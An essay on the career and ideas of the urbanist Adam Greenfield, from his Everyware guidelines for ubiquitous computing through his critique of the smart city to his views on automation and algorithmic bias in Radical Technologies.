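# Adam Greenfield: Designer, Urbanist and Critic of Networked Technology

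## From web design to ubiquitous computing, 1999 to 2008

Adam Greenfield (born 1968) is an American writer and urbanist based in London. He writes about how networked computers affect everyday life, especially in cities, and is mostly critical of the companies that sell them. He had earlier worked for such companies, planning large websites in the early 2000s for clients that included Sony, Toyota and Capgemini. This experience gave people in the trade a reason to listen when he began to criticize it. In *Adam Greenfield, "Everyware"* (Dyer-Bennet, Greenfield and Lebkowsky, 2006), a two-week public interview on the online community The WELL, he described the practice of IT development as "about as close as you can get to 'broken' and still ship product".

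Greenfield came to design indirectly. According to Turbulence's biographical note, *Adam Greenfield*, he finished a degree in cultural studies at New York University in 1989 and worked at various times as a rock critic for *SPIN* magazine, a bicycle messenger in San Francisco and a medic at the Berkeley Free Clinic. From 1995 to 2000 he served in a US Army psychological operations unit, a type of unit that tries to influence what people on the other side believe and do. According to the curriculum vitae in European Forum Alpbach's *Adam Greenfield*, he then worked in Tokyo, as senior information architect at Dentsu/marchFIRST in 2001 and as lead information architect at the local office of Razorfish, a web consultancy, in 2002 and 2003. After that he ran his own consultancy, Studies and Observations, in New York.

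An information architect decides how to organise and label the content of a website or service so that people can find what they need. Greenfield complained that companies called in information architects at the very end, when only cosmetic changes were possible. He had seen handsome, working websites and phone services, some costing millions of dollars, that nobody ever used. He was already interested in phones when he was in Tokyo. Legal Affairs reported that he organised the first international conference on "moblogging" (posting pictures to the web from a phone) there and warned the audience that the phones often failed to send the files.

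Ubiquitous computing is computing built into ordinary objects, rooms and streets rather than confined to separate computers. Mark Weiser of Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in Palo Alto, coined the term in 1988, according to *Ubiquity* (2011), an issue of the *Fibreculture Journal*. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and his colleague John Seely Brown divided the history of computing by the number of people per computer. Many people shared one mainframe, then each person had one personal computer, and after a transition through the internet each person would have many. Weiser wanted these computers to be "effectively invisible to the user", a phrase that Parsons, in *The Mundane Computer*, treats as central to the idea.

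Greenfield took his sense of the subject from Weiser. He was alarmed by the prospect that ordinary acts, such as choosing clothes or finding a parking space, would mean dealing with information systems no more humane or reliable than the computers and phones people already had. He found little of this worry among specialists. At Ubicomp 2002, a meeting of researchers in the field, he asked about usability, called the usability of many websites "atrocious", and got blank stares. One prominent researcher answered that the web of 2002 let people do things that no money could have bought in 1992. Greenfield agreed, but thought this confused utility with usability. He told Dyer-Bennet and colleagues that his standard was a chair, which nobody has to learn to use, which never crashes, and which works the same in any room. Someone making coffee has not decided to use a computer and will not tolerate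 the failures that people forgive in one.

Greenfield also drew on his time in the army. He said psychological operations aim to build an "aura of inevitability" around a change, so that resistance seems pointless. He saw this happening with ubiquitous computing before most of the people it would affect had heard of it, and he wanted to give them a chance to push back.

### Five guidelines

He first set out what designers owed those people in a 2004 essay, "All watched over by machines of loving grace", published in the online magazine *Boxes and Arrows*. Its core also circulates separately as *Ethical Guidelines for Ubiquitous Computing*. Greenfield began with "first, do no harm", which he numbered principle 0 and judged too vague to design from, and followed it with five working guidelines.

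The first is that systems must default to harmlessness, keeping their users physically, psychologically and financially safe. Engineers already aimed for "graceful degradation", in which a failing system loses its functions gradually instead of all at once. Greenfield wanted stronger protection wherever a system takes charge of a person. For example, he wrote that automatically controlled cars and drug-dosing equipment need redundant safety locks.

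Next, a system should disclose itself. Anyone who encounters it must be able to find out immediately who owns it, what it is for and what it can do, much as a radio station identifies itself on air. He also insisted that "seamlessness", the hiding of joins between systems, be optional. He did not require systems to ask for consent to every transmission of data, as a website might, because a room full of sensors would then interrupt its occupants all day.

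A system that is conservative of face avoids embarrassing or shaming people needlessly. Greenfield took an example from the science-fiction writer Thomas Disch, in which a system corrects a man named Chapel, and asked why anyone but Chapel should notice the correction. His concern was wider than data protection. He argued that people get along partly by not knowing everything about one another, and that a system that always reports everyone's exact location destroys the vagueness they depend on.

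Being conservative of time means not complicating ordinary acts. A person should be able to boil a kettle without having to confirm that she wants to. The system should assume that its user is a competent adult who means what she does, and it should offer a universal undo, like the keyboard command, that restores things to how they were a few minutes earlier.

Finally, a system should be deniable, meaning that people must be able to refuse it at any point and lose only the benefit it offers.

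PayPass, a payment card that MasterCard launched at the end of 2005, is a good test of all five. Greenfield discusses it in his first book, *Everyware* (2006). The card holds an RFID chip, which answers a nearby reader by radio, and the holder pays with a tap. It does very well at saving time, although a buyer who regrets a tap can't undo it and has to ask the shop for a refund. It does tolerably well at saving face, as long as the reader does not announce a refused payment to the whole queue, but each purchase also leaves a record of where the buyer was and when.

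The card fails on disclosure, because a tap doesn't show who will keep the record or what they will do with it. Greenfield thought that the seller gained from people not noticing. Later in the WELL interview, Greenfield (2006) cited MasterCard's own figures that PayPass users spent up to 25% more per transaction than people with conventional credit cards, though early users may have been freer spenders to begin with. The extra spending also bears on the harmlessness guideline, which covers financial safety. A harmless default might be a low limit that the holder has to raise herself. The card meets the deniability guideline as long as shops accept other ways to pay, but Hong Kong's Octopus card suggests how that can change. About 95% of residents aged 16 to 65 had used it by 2006, and it let people into offices and dormitories as well as onto ferries, so refusing it could be much more than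 an inconvenience.

The guidelines also conflict here. The tap's speed saves the buyer time but makes her lose track of her spending. To protect her, a designer would have to slow the tap down, for example by displaying a total or asking her to confirm, and the guideline on time rules out that kind of interruption. The buyer might also deny that anybody had harmed her.

### The argument of *Everyware*

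*Everyware: The Dawning Age of Ubiquitous Computing* came out in March 2006. It consists of 81 theses, each a short chapter defending one proposition. In the closing part of the WELL interview (Lebkowsky and Greenfield, 2006), Greenfield called all 81 provisional to some degree, despite their dogmatic appearance, because the reality they described was too new for definitive claims.

Greenfield coined the word "everyware" for ubiquitous computing as people meet it in daily life. He explained in We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with Adam Greenfield* that the existing terms were a mouthful and that each picked out one facet. A transit pass and a floor sensor have little in common technically, but they are alike to the person using them because neither involves any obvious machinery. He wanted a word that would let people without technical training see this similarity. The word had some success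 among designers. For example, *First Fictions and the Parable of the Palace* (Lamantia, 2008) began a column named after it.

In the introduction, which A List Apart published online as *Everyware*, Greenfield granted the appeal of the vision, which he called humane and even compassionate. He worried that the same firms and methods that had produced dropped calls and crashing computers would now shape the bathroom and the street. People cannot switch off or walk away from their surroundings as they can a phone or a computer, and may not even know that a system is operating there. One of his examples is a toilet that tests its user's urine for traces of opiates and reports the result to a doctor, an insurer or the police.

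One thesis in the book holds that everyware is effectively inevitable, while the conclusion tells readers that they get to choose the outcome. Greenfield seems to reinforce the aura of inevitability he wanted to dispel. Four years later, in *Adam Greenfield on Everyware*, he told Gaffney (2010) that the tools and skills had become so cheap and widespread that somebody was bound to sell a networked bathtub. On this reading, such products will inevitably arrive, but their design and the rules around them are open. That makes the two claims consistent, though the introduction's repeated "it is coming" makes the distinction hard to see.

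Greenfield thought designers could still decide quite a lot because the standards were not yet settled. In *Designing for Everyware*, he told Danzico that the moment was like the car industry's first two decades, when steam, electric and petrol cars competed, and wondered where the world would be if manufacturers had settled on electric ones in 1910. Designers also put their own assumptions into a system, whether they mean to or not. *Everyware* describes a Japanese language-teaching project that told students how polite to be by assigning a rank to everyone in the room. This suited a Japanese lesson, but Greenfield argued that a hospital could use a similar ranking, which would seem just as neutral, to decide which patient to treat first. In the book's conclusion, which A List Apart also published, he wrote that he raised such questions to improve the technology and had no wish to scuttle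 it.

His distrust of "seamless" systems follows from this. Weiser's goal was for computers to disappear, but Greenfield thought that people stop questioning what they cannot see, and that hiding how a system works also hides who gains from it and who is at risk. Asked on The WELL for an example, he described a door that opens or stays shut depending on a visitor's political donations. Sensors in the floor identify her by her footsteps, and software looks up her donations in a public database. Each part already existed, at least as a prototype, and only the connection was speculative. Visitors would see some people get through and others not, with no way to tell why.

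Brian Slesinsky, a member of the forum, did not see what was new, since a guard with a list can also turn people away without giving reasons, and they can complain or sue in either case. Greenfield replied that with a guard there is at least somebody to be angry with. In connected systems, the refusal may happen far from its cause, in place and time, and it looks like a technical matter. Slesinsky conceded that automation would make such exclusion cheaper and more common, but he still wanted more realistic cases, since a business that serves the public does not like to baffle its customers. Greenfield answered that everyware would be hard to challenge because it would be subtle. The warning is fair, but the argument is poor, because a harm that nobody can notice cannot serve as evidence. Greenfield had a better case in PayPass, where the company itself had measured the effect.

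### Reception, and the trouble with voluntary rules

Early responses to the book were warm. Mediamatic's *Adam Greenfield* quotes the novelist Bruce Sterling calling it "groundbreaking", "elegant" and "soulful". In *Everyware*, a post on his own site, the web designer Jeffrey Zeldman wrote that the book might do for computing without computers what Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* had done for design in general. He also disclosed that Greenfield was a friend who had worked with him at his studio, Happy Cog.

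Dan Lockton, a designer who kept a blog about products that control their users, reviewed the book more closely in July 2006. He admired it and recommended it to every designer, but doubted the guideline on opting out. He expected such systems to be optional only in the way that Britain's proposed identity cards were, where a person could decline one but would then be shut out of nearly everything. Other specialists criticized Greenfield's methods. He told We Make Money Not Art that Anne Galloway distrusted all guidelines drawn up in advance, and he accepted that her criticism was partly fair. He and the artist Nurri Kim had also designed warning icons for objects that gather data, and his impression was that Victoria Bellotti of PARC thought incomplete icons could be worse than none.

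The book's forecasts also proved weak. In 2006 Greenfield had assured readers that it dealt with things that existed or would exist within eighteen months. In *Everyware* (2010), an interview with the technology site ReadWriteWeb, he admitted that RFID was taking far longer than he had expected, and said that the book's biggest failure of imagination was to miss the reinvention of the phone. That omission also affects the book's argument, because he had used the phone as his example of a technology that people can leave at home. By 2010 he was calling the iPhone the first real everyware device. Much of what he feared had arrived through a device that people chose to buy and carry.

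Lockton's doubt leads to a larger one about whether voluntary guidelines can bind companies that profit from ignoring them. Greenfield had raised this objection himself when he faulted Weiser and Brown for trusting developers to act in the user's interest, even though commercial pressure usually pushes the other way. His own guidelines are also addressed to developers, so the objection applies to them too. Jon Lebkowsky, who led the WELL interview, suggested that the market might reward better design. Greenfield doubted it, because firms that were first or cut corners did well, and the person who bought a system was often not the one who had to use it. In Lebkowsky and Greenfield, he proposed certification, in which an independent body would test products against ethical guidelines and publish the results where buyers could see them.

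Certification might work against bad design that buyers dislike once they learn of it. It would do little about PayPass, where the company gains from the supposed harm and the customer enjoys the convenience. No firm has much reason to seek a certificate that might shrink its customers' purchases by as much as a fifth. Greenfield moved some way towards this view. When discussing billboards with hidden cameras that estimated the age and sex of passers-by, he told Gaffney that the best defence was for the community to agree on regulation of what such systems may collect and do. By 2018, after trying to run a business on his principles, he had gone further. He told Lynam (2018), in *Huh #40*, that one could not at present treat people with respect and also make a profit in technology.

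So the guidelines fail as a means of enforcement, as the objection holds, but they are still somewhat useful as a draft of what a law might require. Greenfield wanted a rule for the billboards that a device must announce that it is gathering information and give people a way to avoid it, which is close to his 2004 guidelines on disclosure and face.

### Teaching the networked city

Even while promoting *Everyware*, Greenfield was more interested in streets than in gadgets. His favourite example of what was coming was an illuminated sign on a New York taxi that showed the advertiser's nearest cash machine and changed as the cab moved. On The WELL, he asked what would happen to a city, and to the line between public and private, once such information was everywhere. He pursued the question at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, where he and Kevin Slavin, of the company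 area/code, taught a course called Urban Computing.

The dates of the course are uncertain. Turbulence dates it to the "2007-2009 academic years", but in the joint interview with We Make Money Not Art, Greenfield described it as a class he was already co-teaching, and Nova (2007) announced that interview on 23 January 2007 in *An interview with Adam Greenfield*. The later end of the range is also hard to reconcile with his leaving for a job at Nokia in Finland in 2008. The academic years 2006–07 and 2007–08 fit both facts best. During the same period he wrote a pamphlet with Mark Shepard, *Urban Computing and Its Discontents* (2007), an overview of information systems in cities, and began work on a book that he planned to call *The City Is Here For You To Use*.

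## Nokia, Urbanscale and the case against the smart city, 2008 to 2014

In 2008 Greenfield moved to Helsinki to work for Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones. His title was head of design direction for service and user-interface design, according to QUT (2009), a university in Brisbane where he spoke. In public he talked about cities more than handsets. He said in Brisbane that phones had become "remote controls" for people's lives, and that people had not thought enough about what computers in lifts and lampposts would do to cities. Two months later, in *Elements of a Networked Urbanism* (2009), a talk in Brighton, he said that many familiar objects had already become devices that gathered and displayed information, and asked why cities should be any different.

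He explained his thinking more fully in *Towards a Newer Urbanism*, a February 2009 interview with UgoTrade. In his planned book, *The City Is Here For You To Use*, he would take the forecasts of *Everyware* as given and ask how to build networked systems without spoiling what was good about cities. He promised a free first edition by 5 June 2009, but the first instalment did not appear until 2013. He also said that the best developers had never needed his five guidelines of 2004, but that people inside large companies could cite them when arguing with colleagues.

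He already disliked the terms "smart" and "context-aware" because they overstated what the products could do. Wikitude, a phone application that labelled the buildings around its user, had impressed the interviewer. Greenfield said that for such an application to be aware of context, a building on Broadway would have to report its own history, and the phone, because its owner had been playing the Velvet Underground, would have to pick out the fact that Andy Warhol once had his studio there. He thought this was a lot of machinery for very little benefit, and called most such services "either trivial, or wildly overambitious". He wanted designers to work on tools for public deliberation and for settling conflicts instead.

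In the same interview, he said he expected environmental damage to end energy-intensive civilisation within about sixty years, and thought designers should meanwhile build systems that "underwrite autonomy". Autonomy requires people to understand the systems around them. In an article for *Wired UK*, quoted in mammoth's *translators for the networked city* (2009), he called the technologies of the networked city "distressingly opaque" even to people who encountered them every day, and said that learning to read them took more time than most people had.

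### Urbanscale

Greenfield left Nokia in 2010 and founded Urbanscale, a design studio in New York. According to its launch statement, reproduced in Bobulate's *Design for networked cities and citizens*, interaction designers, who plan how people operate a device or service, had trouble thinking beyond the screen, while architects and planners understood streets but not networked systems. Urbanscale planned to apply interaction design to cities to make them easier to understand and more pleasant to use. Greenfield called this work networked urbanism, meaning the design of signs, street furniture and applications that give people in a city useful information.

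One of its projects, Farevalue, was meant to show transit riders how much money was left on their cards. According to a podcast summary on Chartable, the team built a working prototype, but Greenfield dropped it because it was unclear who held the relevant patents.

The best-known project was Urbanflow. Since 2009, Helsinki and the advertising company Clear Channel had put more than twenty interactive screens on the city's streets, but the screens showed only advertisements. The city and its partner Forum Virium Helsinki hired the Finnish design firm Nordkapp, which worked with Urbanscale, to show what else the screens could do. Greenfield already had a low opinion of public information kiosks. Innovation Toronto quotes him calling most of them "woefully underutilized", with almost no return on the cost of installing them.

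Core77's *Urbanflow Helsinki*, a design award entry, gives the designers' own account of the project. They observed people in Helsinki and Tallinn, held a workshop with 30 professionals and interviewed city officials. They settled on three functions for the screens: giving directions, showing what was happening nearby (for example, the current noise level on a street), and letting people report problems directly to the city. Urbanscale sketched the physical product and its modular structure, while Nordkapp did most of the rest, including a five-minute video. The result was a concept that Nordkapp hoped to start putting into practice in 2013. In comments printed with the entry, Bruce Sterling called it one of the finest works of speculative design he had seen. Maria Bezaitis was less enthusiastic, observing that people still "simply consume the new and improved data". She seems right about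 the first two functions. The third gives residents something to do, though its value depends on whether the city acts on their reports.

In 2018 Greenfield told Lynam how he had expected to make a living from such work. He wanted people to have useful information as a right, and he expected cities to pay for it because they valued informed residents and because the information would lead to further benefits. But the clients he found always wanted to earn money from each use of the system, generally by mining the data and selling targeted advertising. He said there were respectful ways to do this, but they earned far less, so he concluded that respect and profit did not go together in technology at the time. He had still sounded more hopeful in August 2013, when he told Gregory (2013), in *Networked Devices and Public Space*, that Urbanflow was an attempt to show "healthy sustainable business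 cases" for systems whose first purpose was to benefit citizens.

His example of what the market produces instead is LinkNYC, the kiosks that replaced many of New York's pay phones. He told Lynam that they served only the consortium behind them and whoever received the advertising revenue, and that they did not even show advertisements well. This is too harsh, since the kiosks also provide free Wi-Fi and phone calls, but they fit his account of how advertising revenue shapes a public service. They opened in 2016, after his studio had stopped work, so they cannot be part of the reason it failed.

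Greenfield also blamed himself. He said some of the failure, "maybe even most of it", might have come from his weaknesses in running operations and managing people. If so, it is little evidence about the technology business as a whole. One small studio that lasted about two years would be weak evidence for such a general conclusion anyway, and the steps he describes support only the narrower claim that respectful methods earn less. He told Gregory that the best urban maps came from Bristol's "Legible City" signs, by the design firm City ID. That suggests designers can sell good information for pedestrians, at least on printed signs that collect no data for anyone to sell.

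Sources differ on when Urbanscale stopped. Greenfield dates it from 2010 to "early 2012". London Speaker Bureau, an agency that represents him, says he put the studio on hold in 2013, when he won a fellowship in London. In August 2013 he spoke of its work in the past tense, but it was about to co-publish his next pamphlet, and WNYC's *The Case Against the 'Smart City'* (2016) still introduced him as its managing director. Most likely, the client work ended in early 2012 and the name stayed in use as a publishing imprint and in his biography.

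### *Against the Smart City*

A smart city runs its services on networked sensors, data and software, usually from large technology companies. In a 2013 conference talk, *Another city is possible*, Greenfield closely examined these companies' promotional material and proposed networked urbanism as the alternative. He turned this analysis into a pamphlet, *Against the Smart City*, published in late 2013 as the first part of *The City Is Here For You To Use*.

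The companies are chiefly Siemens, IBM and Cisco. The pamphlet's fourteen short chapters centre on three places that developers planned from scratch, and Pikulski (2023) gives their intended scale. New Songdo, on land reclaimed from the Yellow Sea in South Korea, was a $20–40 billion project for 500,000 people. Masdar, in Abu Dhabi, was to have 40,000 residents and 50,000 commuters. PlanIT Valley, in Portugal, was a $10 billion scheme.

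Greenfield objects first to how the companies treat time and place. They set their cities in a near future that never quite arrives, so nobody can check the claims against experience. They also prefer empty sites, with no existing residents or habits to work around. Shareable's *A Review of Adam Greenfield’s Against the Smart City* quotes his complaint that PlanIT Valley's designers gave shopping, housing, research and entertainment a separate quarter each, "there to remain". He traces this to Le Corbusier's plans of the 1920s and to Brasília. Urbanists had since concluded that cities work best when they mix uses, but he found little sign that the planners had taken this into account. The planners also left out informal work and the help that neighbours give each other. Living PlanIT, the company behind the Portuguese scheme, used the phrase "occupant support and convenience systems" for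 everything a city offers its inhabitants, from dive bars to flower festivals.

Greenfield's most detailed criticism is of a prediction Siemens made in a 2008 company publication, that cities would one day have countless autonomous computer systems with "perfect knowledge of users' habits and energy consumption". He argues that sensors would have to capture everything relevant, although they can only record what is measurable, and that the system would have to interpret each act correctly. People would also have to hide nothing and behave as they would if they weren't being measured, yet police officers write extra tickets when they have a quota to meet, and commanders reclassify assaults to make a district look safer.

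IBM executives told Greenfield in 2011 that "the data is the data". He replies that moving an air-quality sensor up or down a few metres changes the reading, and that a slight change in how police classify crimes can make a neighbourhood look more or less dangerous. People make these choices, and they may have an interest in the result.

If software distributes a city's resources, whoever writes it makes political decisions, and Greenfield found nothing in the companies' literature about holding that person to account. The platforms would also be private property, with information going only to those who could pay for it. Siemens wrote of the "goal" of such a city, which he thought close to self-parody. An army or a company can have a goal, but he asked what the goal of Cleveland or Karachi was.

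The companies also assumed that a city's problems have a best solution that software can find. Greenfield answers that residents hold conflicting and equally valid ideas of the good. More police on a street will reassure some people, make others uneasy and put still others in danger. Gentrification brings new shops and displaces the people who gave the neighbourhood its character. He concludes that a city can have no Pareto-optimal solutions.

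This misuses the term. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could benefit one person without harming another, and cities have plenty of outcomes like that. If a city can afford one new fire station and two districts want it, either site is Pareto-optimal, because moving the station would help one district only by hurting the other. The criterion gives no basis for choosing between them. Greenfield cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 paper "The impossibility of a Paretian liberal", but Sen instead proved that no rule for collective choice can always follow unanimous preferences and also leave at least two people free to decide one private matter each.

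The mistake does not undermine Greenfield's main point, and the corrected version may be stronger. A computer could list all the efficient options, but choosing one means deciding whose interests count for more. In 2017 he told Lawrence, in *Emerging Technology*, that municipal politics means roughly accommodating as many demands as possible without doing too much injury to anyone else's. He said that technocratic management treats that work with contempt.

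His historical example is the New York City-RAND Institute, which brought the methods of defence analysis to the city's fire department in the 1970s. Its analysts used response times to work out where fire stations should go. They measured the time until a fire company arrived, rather than until it began fighting the fire, and they refused to account for traffic. The department's leaders changed the recommendations to suit internal factions and outside critics. The city closed companies in some of its most vulnerable districts and opened others where there was little danger. Greenfield, who relies on Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, says that large parts of the South Bronx burned down as a direct result.

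In the pamphlet he says it is impossible to know whether a better model, or a less political use of this one, would have prevented the disaster. A year later, in *Can We Outsmart the Smart City?*, an essay for the design magazine *Icon*, he wrote that even a perfect process would not have changed the outcome "one iota". The earlier position is more careful, because a bad model and political interference both contributed and the case cannot show how much harm either did alone. A believer in models could still put all the blame on the politicians. The case is better evidence against Siemens's use of the word "autonomous", because it shows that officials adjusted a model's results as soon as power was at stake.

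### Do the planned cities matter?

Shareable's reviewer agreed with nearly all of this but still found the pamphlet a slog. The companies' claims seemed so absurd to him that he wondered why anyone would put this much effort into refuting them. Greenfield had anticipated the question. He conceded that the smart city of Songdo may have "died aborning", but thought its assumptions had already passed into what the same companies were proposing for "other, realer cities". In his account, a marketing department publishes a claim, and technology bloggers, who have to post several times a day, repeat it. A junior official searching for information finds what looks like a consensus and pastes it into a presentation. By the time a committee has to decide, few people in the room are confident enough to object. This account is plausible, and parts of it will be familiar to people who have worked in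 large organisations, but it does not document an actual case.

The geographers Shelton, Zook and Wiig (2015) made the scholarly version of the objection in *The ‘actually existing smart city’*. They argued that Songdo, Masdar and PlanIT Valley are exceptions that show little about how data is changing government elsewhere. In most places, officials add technology piece by piece, and it fits awkwardly with existing institutions. They listed Greenfield among the smart city's critics and thought such critics tended to accept too readily the companies' picture of it as a single project that unfolds as its sellers intend.

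They looked instead at places such as Louisville, Kentucky, where the city government released data on vacant properties. The data often appeared as heat maps, which only confirmed that vacancy was worst in the poor and largely Black West End. A neighbourhood organisation then did its own survey with pen and paper, and found a bigger and older problem than the official figures showed. Residents could use their own data to argue back, so data did not simply strengthen whoever governed.

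Greenfield's *Icon* essay came out in December 2014, soon after their paper appeared online. He does not mention them, but he extends his case to existing cities. He discusses the operations centre that IBM built for Rio de Janeiro for some $40 million, and gives a London example very like the Louisville one. Leila Laksari, a community activist in Harringay, had a small grant to study what might persuade people to leave their cars at home. Her budget was about a tenth of what a richer neighbouring district received, on the theory that poor people would not change their habits whatever the incentive. She paid unemployed residents and young people at risk to interview their neighbours. By Greenfield's account, they collected more detailed data than anyone had before, at far lower cost, and gained confidence from doing it. He says sensors could have counted the bus journeys, but the money and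 the knowledge would have left the area.

Shelton and colleagues make the stronger argument about what cities have actually built. The pamphlet is good evidence of what the companies promised in their brochures, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the cities that bought from them. Greenfield reports that some company employees, when pressed, said they only meant to put sensors on infrastructure and adjust things like street lighting to demand. He replied that they should talk to their copywriters. That is a fair comment on the advertising, but it leaves the more modest product largely unexamined.

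He told Gizmodo, in *The Dark Side of the “Smart City”*, that the pamphlet was "essentially hygienic", meant to clear away bad ideas before he set out better ones. He also said that networked tools tended towards surveillance no more strongly than they tended to spread knowledge and power more widely, and that people could choose to reinforce the latter tendency.

### The LSE fellowship and open data

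LSE Cities, a research centre of the London School of Economics, awarded Greenfield its first Senior Urban Fellowship in 2013. He held it from January to September 2014, according to LSE Cities (2014). In his project, *Urban intelligences, subjects and subjectivities*, he examined how people experience a city full of networked systems. He asked whether they understood what happened when they tapped an Oyster card, London's transit pass, or how police used large datasets to anticipate crime. He also asked whether they felt able to affect such systems, and whether technology could bring strangers together as older shared experiences of the city had. He planned to produce guidelines for designing these systems as common resources. The programme included a public event on urban data in March and a "walkshop", a workshop held on foot, around Elephant and Castle in June.

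He also began to say what kind of government he wanted. Next City reported a talk in New York in which he favoured assemblies of about 150 people, roughly the number of real relationships the anthropologist Robin Dunbar thinks one person can maintain. Technology could help larger groups to deliberate, but he did not want them to rely on simple votes, which don't record people's reasons. Two people might disagree about regulating Airbnb, for example, when both want good places to stay. That case is easier than one in which a landlord would rather let to tourists than to the current tenant, because their interests conflict and asking both for their reasons won't change that. Greenfield had made the same point when he wrote that a city cannot satisfy all its residents at once.

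Throughout these years he wanted cities to open their data. In August 2013 he told Gregory that everyone, not just administrators, should get feeds on bicycle accidents and traffic jams. His model was the "View Source" command in web browsers, which had let people see how a page worked and learn to make their own. He also praised Digital Divide Partnership, which put cameras in the lobbies of New York housing projects and sent the pictures to residents instead of the police, so that neighbours would recognise people rather than a guard in a distant control room doing so.

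Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign in which loosely organised online groups attacked women connected with video games, changed Greenfield's mind about open access to data from public objects. He told Shen Goodman, in *Too Smart for Their Own Good*, that he had seen it as the best protection against companies and the state, which he had regarded as the main threats to individuals. He now thought that a directed swarm of hostile people might be more dangerous than either, because they could patiently collect data on someone who had annoyed them, work out where she lived and when she was at home, and use it against her. He attributed his failure to see this earlier to his comfort and privilege. Because unlimited open access would give harassers an effective tool, he wanted to rethink the idea "from the ground up".

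He also doubted that open data achieved much. Enthusiasts wanted to give residents air-quality sensors, but he said that people already knew who the worst polluters were and lacked the power to stop them. Without that power, he thought, more measurement would only discourage them.

The harassment argument is strong against only some kinds of data. A yearly count of bicycle accidents at each junction would not help a stalker, so Greenfield could have kept that part of his proposal. But a resident who wanted to harass a neighbour could use the lobby cameras to learn when she came home.

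## Radical Technologies and the argument about automation, 2015 to 2018

The rest of *The City Is Here For You To Use* became a different book. In *radical technologies*, a review for the Australian magazine *The Monthly*, Ludlam recounts how an editor provoked Greenfield to widen its scope, until a book about cities had become a "sprawling survey" of how networked technologies shape people's choices. Verso, a left-wing publisher, published it in June 2017 as *Radical Technologies: The Design of Everyday Life*. Greenfield wrote it after his studio, Urbanscale, failed, and by then he had little faith that good design could withstand commercial pressure.

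Greenfield's *Radical Technologies* (2017) covers, in order, the smartphone, the internet of things, augmented reality, digital fabrication, cryptocurrency, other uses of the blockchain, automation, machine learning and artificial intelligence. In a London talk that July, transcribed in Virtual Futures' *Radical Technologies* (2017), he said he meant "radical" in its original sense, because these technologies change people's relation to their surroundings at the root. The title does not mean that they will liberate anyone.

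Greenfield asks what each technology does once people are using it, and who gains. He called himself "kind of an empiricist" who took neither vendors' promises nor pessimists' warnings on faith. The computer scientist Armando Fox, in a review titled *Radical Technologies* on his own site, compares this approach to the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's saying that the purpose of a system is what it does. For example, Google Maps lists Uber beside driving and public transport as if it were just another way to travel. Google Home books restaurants through OpenTable, which charges the restaurant without the diner noticing.

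Greenfield's method works best in his treatment of digital fabrication. Enthusiasts said that 3D printers would end scarcity by letting anyone make anything. Greenfield told Lawrence that 3D printing came closer to serving utopian aims than any other technology in the book, but that it would need very cheap energy, cheap and sustainable raw material, and people who could design objects. He had worked around such tools for years and couldn't model a spoon. According to Fox's account of the book, people were instead using 3D printing to get things that the market couldn't supply because they were one-offs or illegal.

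He was just as doubtful about the blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers check, so that no bank or state has to vouch for it. Its promoters called it "trustless", but Greenfield replied that it only moves trust to institutions that are less accountable and that fewer people understand. Some of his friends on the left hoped it would help communities govern themselves without a state. He shared the goal, but thought they would do better to set up neighbourhood councils.

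In the chapter on the internet of things, Greenfield warns that harmless data can become dangerous in other hands, which he had come to see through Gamergate. *Tecnologie radicali di Adam Greenfield* (Giovagnoli, 2017) retells his example of the Dutch population records of 1936, which included people's ethnic origin and later fell into Nazi hands.

Greenfield admitted that there was little evidence of the effects of many of these technologies, which makes it hard to judge them by their effects. This is especially a problem in the last part of the book, where he often makes forecasts.

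### Control at work, then the loss of work

The automation chapter is subtitled "The Annihilation of Work", but Greenfield is more persuasive about people who still have jobs. He thought they would lose control over their work before they lost the work itself. Before their interview, he and Lawrence had bought coffee at a shop where a camera at the till faced the customers. Greenfield was willing to bet that it would eventually let people pay by face recognition. The cashier did not know what it was for and grew frustrated when he asked. Greenfield may have been wrong about the camera, which could have been there to read codes from customers' phones, but the cashier had no say in it either way. Greenfield added that Americans who get health insurance through their employer are in an especially poor position to object.

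Greenfield acknowledged that this began before computers. Early twentieth-century managers had already split skilled trades into small, repeated tasks that were easy to teach and monitor, and he thought the same was now happening to creative and managerial work. According to Giovagnoli, the book describes software that manages workers' time and rates their productivity, sometimes with biometric devices, and predicts that the remaining workers will have to do more, faster, for less pay. It makes sense that such monitoring would come before job losses, since measuring each step of a job also shows an employer which steps a machine could do.

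His main example of job losses was truck driving, by one count the most common occupation in 29 of the 50 American states. He expected it to be among the first jobs to disappear. In *Adam Greenfield on Radical Technologies*, a set of videos from his publisher, he also warned that AI would replace more than physical labour (Greenfield, 2017). Advertising people used to tell him that a machine could replace a nurse but never a creative director. He would ask if they knew what a Markov chain was, and say that he could generate new campaigns from the whole record of twentieth-century advertising.

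Greenfield got the order of automation wrong. By 2023, generative models were writing advertising copy and making pictures on demand, while driverless trucks were still mostly in trials. He was right that creative work was not safe, but his reasoning was poor, because a simple Markov chain picks each word by looking only at the few words before it and could not have written a usable campaign.

A better example is the "Next Rembrandt", which Greenfield discusses in an undated interview in the magazine *The Technosceptic*. The project's team digitised Rembrandt's known paintings, measured features such as the distance between the eyes, and used the results to generate a new portrait. Greenfield said he could not have told it from the real ones. He also said he was no art historian, so his reaction is weak evidence of the painting's quality, but better evidence of what a client might accept.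 He was more worried that someone could do this to any artist's work without the artist's knowledge or consent.

At Virtual Futures he said that a society with few jobs would need a "post-human politics", and admitted that he did not know what that would look like. He liked the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only alongside public health care and a right to housing. Otherwise, he argued, private companies would take the money in fees for services that the state used to provide.

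### Bias and the loan officer

Machine learning software derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. A review of the book in Public Seminar quotes Greenfield's warning that the "pernicious systemic bias" of public institutions can enter such systems. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the police have patrolled one district heavily for years, their records will show more crime there, and a program trained on those records will send more officers there. These officers then record more crime, which seems to confirm the prediction. Greenfield also thought that institutions trusted algorithms as objective and liked them because they were more obedient than people, which would make the bias harder to challenge.

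Greenfield gave Lawrence the example of someone applying for a loan. In the past, he said, a loan officer could explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's paperwork did not check out or that "he looked shifty". The officer was accountable for the decision, at least in principle, and the bank had procedures for reversing it. A neural network, a program governed by a very large number of learned numerical weights, gives only a result. It might have marked the applicant down for filling in the form in block capitals, because people who do so tend to repay at a different rate. The applicant would never find out, and even the bank could not be sure. He concluded that demands for algorithmic accountability, though well meant and even right in principle, were "misguided", because these systems would soon be too sophisticated for anyone to find out how they reached their decisions.

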